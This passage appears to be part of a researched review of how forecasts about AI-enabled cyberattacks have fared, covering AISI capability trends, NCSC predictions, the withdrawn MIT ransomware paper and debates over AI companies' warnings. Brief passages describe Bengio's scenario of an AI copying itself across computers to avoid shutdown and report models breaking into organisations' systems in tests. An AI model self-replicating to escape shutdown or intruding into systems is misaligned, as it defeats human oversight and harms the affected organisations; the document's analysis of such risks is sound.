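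Aksela and colleagues' own forecasts, from December 2022, were more accurate. They expected AI to find vulnerabilities for attackers, and to automate campaigns, between the end of 2024 and the end of 2027. In May 2026, Google disclosed the first zero-day exploit that it believed attackers had built with AI, and the large agent campaigns followed that autumn. Both fall inside the window, though a three-year window is fairly easy to hit. Aksela and colleagues were too late in their forecast for attacks that plan themselves and adapt to what they find, which they expected after 2027.

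In November 2025, AISI estimated that the length of hacking tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its estimate was every 4.7 months. These figures are precise enough to show how large an error can be. Neither was a forecast with a probability attached, but people use such trends to look ahead.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, released in late September 2025, succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that take an expert 16 minutes. Mythos Preview appeared a little over six months later.

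| Assumed doubling time | Calculation | Expected task length in April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 8 months | 16 × 2^(6.3/8) | about 28 minutes |
| 4.7 months | 16 × 2^(6.3/4.7) | about 41 minutes |

This calculation is rough because AISI fitted its trends to many models, not only Sonnet 4.5, but both results are far below the eight-hour tasks that Mythos Preview completed. The eight-month trend was the best evidence available in November 2025, yet anyone who relied on it would have greatly underestimated AI cyber capabilities the following spring.

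### Forecasts whose time has not run out

Many of the warnings of 2026 can't be scored yet.

| Forecast | Deadline | Stated probability |
|---|---|---|
| AI companies: a major AI catastrophe, most likely a cyberattack | April to October 2027 | None |
| NCSC: AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on British critical infrastructure | 2028 | Highly likely |
| NCSC: China, Russia and other states routinely using AI in cyber operations for geopolitical ends | 2028 | Highly likely |
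| NCSC's chief executive, Richard Horne: attackers using AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale | 2028 | None |
| Horne: an unprecedented rise in cyber incidents | "Coming months" from November 2026 | "Real prospect" |

The NCSC published its latest forecasts in November, in its annual review and in a third assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, which covers the period to 2028. The ransomware forecast is the most useful because it specifies a kind of attack, a country and a date. It uses "highly likely", which means a probability of 80 to 90%, so its Brier score would be 0.64 to 0.81 if no such attack happened by that date.

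Other versions of the same warning imply different probabilities. AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Britain "will likely" face AI attacks on its infrastructure, which would mean only 55 to 75% on the official scale, but its headline said that Britain "will" face them. The NCSC's own press release, *Cyber chief*, was headed "UK facing AI-powered attacks on critical infrastructure within two years". Taken literally, both headlines forecast the attacks with certainty, and a forecast made with certainty scores 1 if the event does not happen.

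The press release's phrase "within two years", counted from 3 November 2026, suggests that "by 2028" means late in 2028 and not the start of the year. But the meaning of "AI-powered malware" is still unclear. If it includes ransomware that a programmer wrote with a chatbot's help, such an attack could happen without anyone being able to tell that AI was involved. If it means malware that queries a model while running, as PromptLock did, investigators could identify it from the program itself, and the forecast would be a much stronger claim.

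The forecast about China and Russia is harder to test, because states hide their operations and "routinely" has no defined threshold. If all ordinary use of AI counts, the forecast may already be true, because state-backed groups were using chatbots by early 2024. A stricter test would be whether most operations that investigators uncover in 2028 use AI for an important step.

Horne had predicted a few months earlier that attackers would use AI to exploit known flaws in old technology at scale by 2028, according to Computer Weekly's *Hostile states launched 200 attacks on UK infrastructure in five months*. The autumn's agent campaigns arguably already fit that forecast, if old websites count as old technology. If he meant factory controllers and hospital equipment, public evidence that attackers have used AI against them is still limited.

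Horne's warning of an unprecedented rise in cyberattacks in the coming months has the shortest deadline. Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that Horne expected the rise because AI could find long-tolerated weaknesses on a new scale, not because it had invented new ways to attack. In June, the Five Eyes agencies had similarly given a timeline of "months" for AI's effect on hacking and defence, but they didn't specify how to test whether the forecast was right.

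Horne's warning could at least be tested against the NCSC's own counts. The agency rated 80 incidents as nationally significant in the year to August 2026, according to Constantin. It had counted 204 in its previous annual review, so even a doubling to 160 over the next year would not be unprecedented by that measure.

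## Who gave the warnings, and why some were doubted

Unlike the NCSC, many of those who have warned about AI and cyberattacks have products to sell, which is one reason people have doubted them. In the best-known warnings about AI in 2023, researchers and AI developers said surprisingly little about hacking.

### The public statements of 2023

On 22 March 2023, the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) asked AI companies to stop training models more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 31,000 people have since signed it. The letter raised concerns about propaganda, lost jobs and loss of control over civilisation, but did not mention cyberattacks. Europol warned about AI-written phishing five days later.

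In May, the heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind joined Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many other researchers in signing a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of human extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023). They again did not mention cyberattacks.

Amodei was one of three witnesses who testified before a US Senate subcommittee on 25 July 2023. His *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023) has a separate section on biology. Anthropic had spent six months studying biological risks with biosecurity specialists, and found that models could fill in some of the difficult steps towards a weapon, though unreliably. Amodei only suspected that "similar misuse may be possible" in hacking. The Star's *US senators express bipartisan alarm about AI, focusing on biological attack* (2023)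 reported that the senators' alarm also centred on biology.

In July 2023 Amodei told the Senate that he expected grave threats within two to three years, but he gave almost no evidence for his timing on hacking. The timing was good, because between July 2025 and July 2026 Anthropic caught an extortionist and a Chinese espionage group using Claude, and then built Mythos Preview. But Amodei had also feared misuse "on a grand scale", and the two campaigns were much smaller than that.

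*Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023) described computer viruses that could defeat existing defences, and noted that people without expertise had got GPT-4 to help them find vulnerabilities. Bengio also asked whether a superhuman AI with internet access and a bank account could get into other computers and copy itself so that nobody could shut it down. He argued that nobody could guarantee this was impossible. That is fair if an AI is superhuman at hacking, but it doesn't show how likely such an attack is.

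The third witness, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, wanted regulators to take an AI system off the market immediately if it copied itself or broke into other computers, two of the behaviours he said should be unacceptable (Russell, 2023, *Stuart Russell Testifies on AI Regulation at U.S. Senate Hearing*). Applied literally, his rule would have covered Claude Opus 4.7 and Mythos 5, which broke into real organisations' systems in tests that Anthropic disclosed three years later.

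In November, 28 countries and the European Union agreed on *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK Government, 2023). They said they were "especially concerned" about cybersecurity and biotechnology, but they covered hacking in only part of one sentence and described no particular kind of attack. The discussion paper the British government had released a week earlier was much more specific.

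These statements said little about cyberattacks, partly because they focused mainly on the worst possible outcome. The NotPetya cyberattack cost perhaps $10 billion, while a pandemic can kill millions of people. The models of 2023 were also poor at hacking. Security firms and police agencies were instead trying to predict what criminals would do next, so they wrote about phishing and malware.

### What each group knew and what it stood to gain

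The people who warned about hacking, or played down the warnings, fall roughly into five groups. The groups overlap, because AI developers employ both safety researchers and experienced hackers.

| Group | Main evidence | What it could gain | Harms it stressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety researchers | Theory and tests of models | Funding and influence over regulation | Loss of control, including AI that attacks systems on its own |
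| AI developers | Tests before release and records of what users ask for | Sales, a reputation for responsibility and rules that suit them | Biology in 2023; hacking with AI agents and software flaws from 2025 |
| Security firms | Attacks on customers and posts on criminal forums | Sales of protection | Phishing, malware and ransomware |
| Government agencies | Intelligence and victims' reports | Larger budgets and less blame if an attack comes | Fraud at first, then attacks on infrastructure |
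| Working security professionals | The incidents they deal with | Standing among colleagues and money for basic security | Stolen passwords and unpatched systems |

The companies that sell AI models usually have the best evidence of what the models can do. They can test a model months before anyone else sees it and read what their customers type. Outsiders often can't check the companies' claims, which was the main complaint about Anthropic's espionage report in November 2025.

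A company's warning can also go against its interests. Amodei told the Senate that strict safety tests might slow AI development substantially and that this might be necessary. But a company that already tests its models carefully has less to lose from such rules than its rivals do.

Working security professionals see what attackers did, often in great detail. That makes them good judges of how attackers use AI and how much damage they do, but recent incidents are a poor guide to what the next model will be able to do. Some of the arguments between these professionals and AI researchers were about this difference between what attackers had done and what models could do. A professional who had never seen an attack run by AI and a researcher who had watched a model carry one out in a laboratory could both be right.

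Security firms see attacks on many customers, so they should be well placed to measure how often attackers use AI. But they also sell protection against those attacks, which gives them an incentive to find that AI use is common.

### The paper that said 80% of ransomware attacks used AI

In an April 2025 working paper, *Rethinking the Cybersecurity Arms Race*, two researchers from the business school MIT Sloan and two employees of the security firm Safe Security wrote that AI "drives 80% of the ransomware attacks" (Siegel, Zeijlemaker and colleagues, 2025). Of the 2,811 attacks they had collected from 2023 and 2024, they attributed 2,272 (80.83%) to groups that used AI.

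| Ransomware group | Attacks | Source cited beside the group's name |
|---|---|---|
| LockBit | 815 | US government advisory |
| RansomHub | 548 | US government advisory |
| Akira | 314 | Web page about AI attacks expected in 2025 |
| ALPHV/BlackCat | 189 | US government advisory |
| BlackBasta | 155 | US government advisory |
| Cactus | 93 | Security firm's account of stopping an attack |
| DragonForce | 84 | Notice of an attack on one company |
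| FunkSec | 74 | Check Point's research on the group's use of AI |
| **Total** | **2,272** | |

The eight groups' attacks add up to exactly 2,272. The figure therefore includes every attack by every group on the list, whether or not it involved AI. By this method, if one LockBit member had used a chatbot to write one email, all 815 of the gang's attacks would count as AI-driven.

The evidence that the groups used AI was also weak. The four groups listed with US government advisories account for 1,707 attacks, three-quarters of those the paper attributed to AI. Gooding (2025), in *Security Community Slams MIT-linked Report Claiming AI Powers 80% of Ransomware*, reported that none of those advisories mentions AI, and that the paper never defined what made an attack "AI-enabled". The source for Akira was a prediction about 2025, which can't show what the gang did in the two years before. Check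 Point's research on FunkSec does concern the group's use of AI, but FunkSec carried out only 74 of the 2,811 attacks (2.6%).

Siegel and colleagues even gave WannaCry and NotPetya as examples of "AI-powered" attacks. Both date from 2017, and neither used AI.

The 80% figure still spread. In September, Sivesind (2025) wrote in *When Ransomware Meets AI* that it "isn't theoretical". TechRadar's *Only 20% of ransomware is not powered by AI* told readers to expect that share to shrink.

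In late October the security researcher Kevin Beaumont called the paper "absolutely ridiculous". He said it described, without any evidence, almost every major ransomware group as using AI, and that this was untrue of the many groups he monitors. It also listed Emotet, malware that he said had not existed for many years. Marcus Hutchins said he had burst out laughing at the title and laughed harder at the method, according to TechRadar's *Well, that is awkward*.

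MIT had taken the paper offline by 31 October and put up a note that it was being updated after "some recent reviews". An editor also removed the references to it from MIT Sloan's article on the subject, *AI cyberattacks and three pillars for defense* (Church). The article also got a more neutral title, according to Techzine's *Report on AI-driven ransomware gave misleading picture*.

Michael Siegel, the first author, replied that the paper's main points were that ransomware gangs were using AI more, that "we should find a way to measure it", and that companies could prepare. These points are reasonable, but very different from the claim in the title. It is also odd to call for a way to measure something after publishing a figure for it to two decimal places.

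Gooding noted that companies pay to take part in the MIT programme that published the paper. Safe Security sells an AI system for assessing cyber risk, and the paper advised organisations to use AI to manage it. None of this makes the figure wrong, but people treated a security firm's claim as independent research because it carried MIT's name.

The episode probably made the next warning harder to believe, because professionals had just seen a respected university withdraw a claim about AI attacks. Anthropic's espionage report, published two weeks later, described a real campaign, but Beaumont was again among the critics.

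### GPT-2 and the charge of marketing

Critics who think AI companies exaggerate the danger of their products often cite GPT-2, a text generator that OpenAI announced in February 2019. OpenAI published only a small version at first, because it feared that people would use the full one for fake news, impersonation, spam and phishing. It released larger versions in stages and the full model in November, when it said it had seen no strong evidence of misuse. Amodei, then OpenAI's research director, co-wrote the GPT-2 paper.

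Many researchers complained at the time that OpenAI was stirring up fear and preventing others from checking its work. Delaying GPT-2 also achieved little, because two recent graduates built and published their own version that August. The model turned out to be too weak to do much harm. The harms OpenAI had warned of did arrive, but several years later and with much better models.

Anthropic faced the same suspicion when it held back Mythos Preview in April 2026. Daniel Stenberg of curl and Bruce Schneier dismissed the publicity as marketing.

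The arrangement did have commercial advantages. Anthropic offered its partners $100 million in credits to use its models, and gave $4 million to open-source security organisations. The credits cost Anthropic less than their face value because they pay for its own service, and they introduced some of the world's largest software companies to its newest model. Two of the partners, Amazon and Google, were already investors in Anthropic.

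Willison, an independent software developer, agreed that calling a model too dangerous to release is "a great way to build buzz". He still thought the caution was warranted this time, even though he would not get access himself. He had already noticed a growing number of credible security professionals, some with no connection to Anthropic, warning about how well models could find flaws.

People who tested the model but did not sell it gave the better answer to these doubts. Notably, AISI saw it complete a simulated attack that no earlier model had completed, and Firefox's developers credited it with finding most of the security bugs they fixed that April. No comparable evidence existed for GPT-2 in 2019, when OpenAI could describe possible misuse but could not point to any actual damage or repairs.

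These results support Anthropic's claim that the model was unusually good at hacking. They leave some technical doubts open, such as how much of the work smaller models could have done, and they don't show the company's motives. The announcement was probably broadly accurate and also good for business.

### Experts who changed their minds

Bengio changed his mind early about how soon AI would match people at most mental tasks. He had once expected it to take between a few decades and a century, but by July 2023 he expected it to take between a few years and a couple of decades. He changed his estimate because he was surprised by how much more capable a familiar method became with more data and computing power, without any new scientific idea, and by how human ChatGPT could seem in conversation.

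He changed his mind about what AI might become, so the change did not depend on evidence from real cyberattacks. Almost three years later, two maintainers of widely used software changed their views for a more practical reason.

Stenberg had complained in January 2024 that people were sending him chatbot-written reports of security flaws that did not exist. The better-written ones wasted the most time, because he had to read further before he could dismiss them. In January 2026 he announced the end of curl's cash rewards for reported flaws, partly to discourage such reports. By April, according to Willison, he was describing a flood of reports with less "slop", many of them "really good".

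Greg Kroah-Hartman of Linux, who noticed the same improvement, said the bad reports had been "kind of funny" and hadn't really worried his team.

Both men changed their minds because of reports they could check themselves. They are unusually good witnesses because neither had an AI model to sell and Stenberg had been one of the best-known critics of AI-written reports. A month after praising the new reports, Stenberg dismissed the publicity about Mythos. He had come to believe that AI could find real flaws, but he did not believe Mythos was as exceptional as its maker said.

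The maintainers' experience is also limited, because they see the flaws that people report to them, not the ones that attackers find and keep to themselves. Their evidence is about what AI can do. Good evidence that attackers were using it came several months later, from the large agent campaigns.

### Whether extreme scenarios distract from present threats

Security professionals still disagree about whether talk of AI catastrophes does more harm than good. Sceptics argue that attention is limited. During the dispute over the MIT paper, the researcher Martin Zugec said that one of the biggest AI-related security problems was an "obsession with fictional threats" while organisations neglected basic precautions. Beaumont pointed out that real ransomware attacks mostly began with stolen passwords, which worked because the victims did not require a second proof of identity.

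Surveys can make the problem worse. That October, a magazine for security managers reported a survey of 1,100 security leaders, sponsored by the security firm CrowdStrike, in which 38% named AI-enabled ransomware as their top concern. Gooding noted that the survey contained no evidence of such attacks. Beaumont said he had never seen one, and more than 400 people responded to his post, many of them sceptical of such reports. Harlan Carvey, a threat analyst, said that such surveys measure what security leaders fear. Those fears may come from earlier headlines, and the survey results then lead to more headlines.

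Beaumont blamed the firms and journalists, but also placed much of the blame on the security leaders who had answered the survey. That seems fair, since they decide what their organisations spend money on. But it is hard to tell how much harm the exaggeration did. Gooding wrote that inflated statistics affect how organisations set priorities and spend money, but gave no example of an organisation that had neglected its passwords because it was worried about AI.

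The other side thinks waiting is more dangerous. Bengio told the Senate that governments must not wait for a crisis before acting. Russell thought it far better to prepare and "find we have plenty of time to spare" than to prepare too late. Events in 2026 have strengthened their case. When Zugec and Beaumont made their remarks in October 2025, no model could finish AISI's simulated attack on a company. A year later, hackers were running agents against hundreds of organisations at once.

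The sceptics' practical advice has held up better through this change than their view of the threat. The NCSC thought ordinary security measures, which Beaumont had recommended, would have stopped nearly all the agent attacks it saw in the autumn of 2026. A small company therefore needs much the same defences against an AI agent as against a teenager with a stolen password. Robert Lee's view that the threat to infrastructure is smaller than people imagine and worse than most realise is compatible with both the warnings and the doubts about them.

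The disagreement matters more for governments and the makers of widely used software than for most companies, which would gain more from requiring a second proof of identity than from any plan for an AI catastrophe. But a second proof of identity won't fix a flaw that lets attackers skip the login page, replace a water company's controller that no longer gets updates, or give Stenberg more time to read reports.
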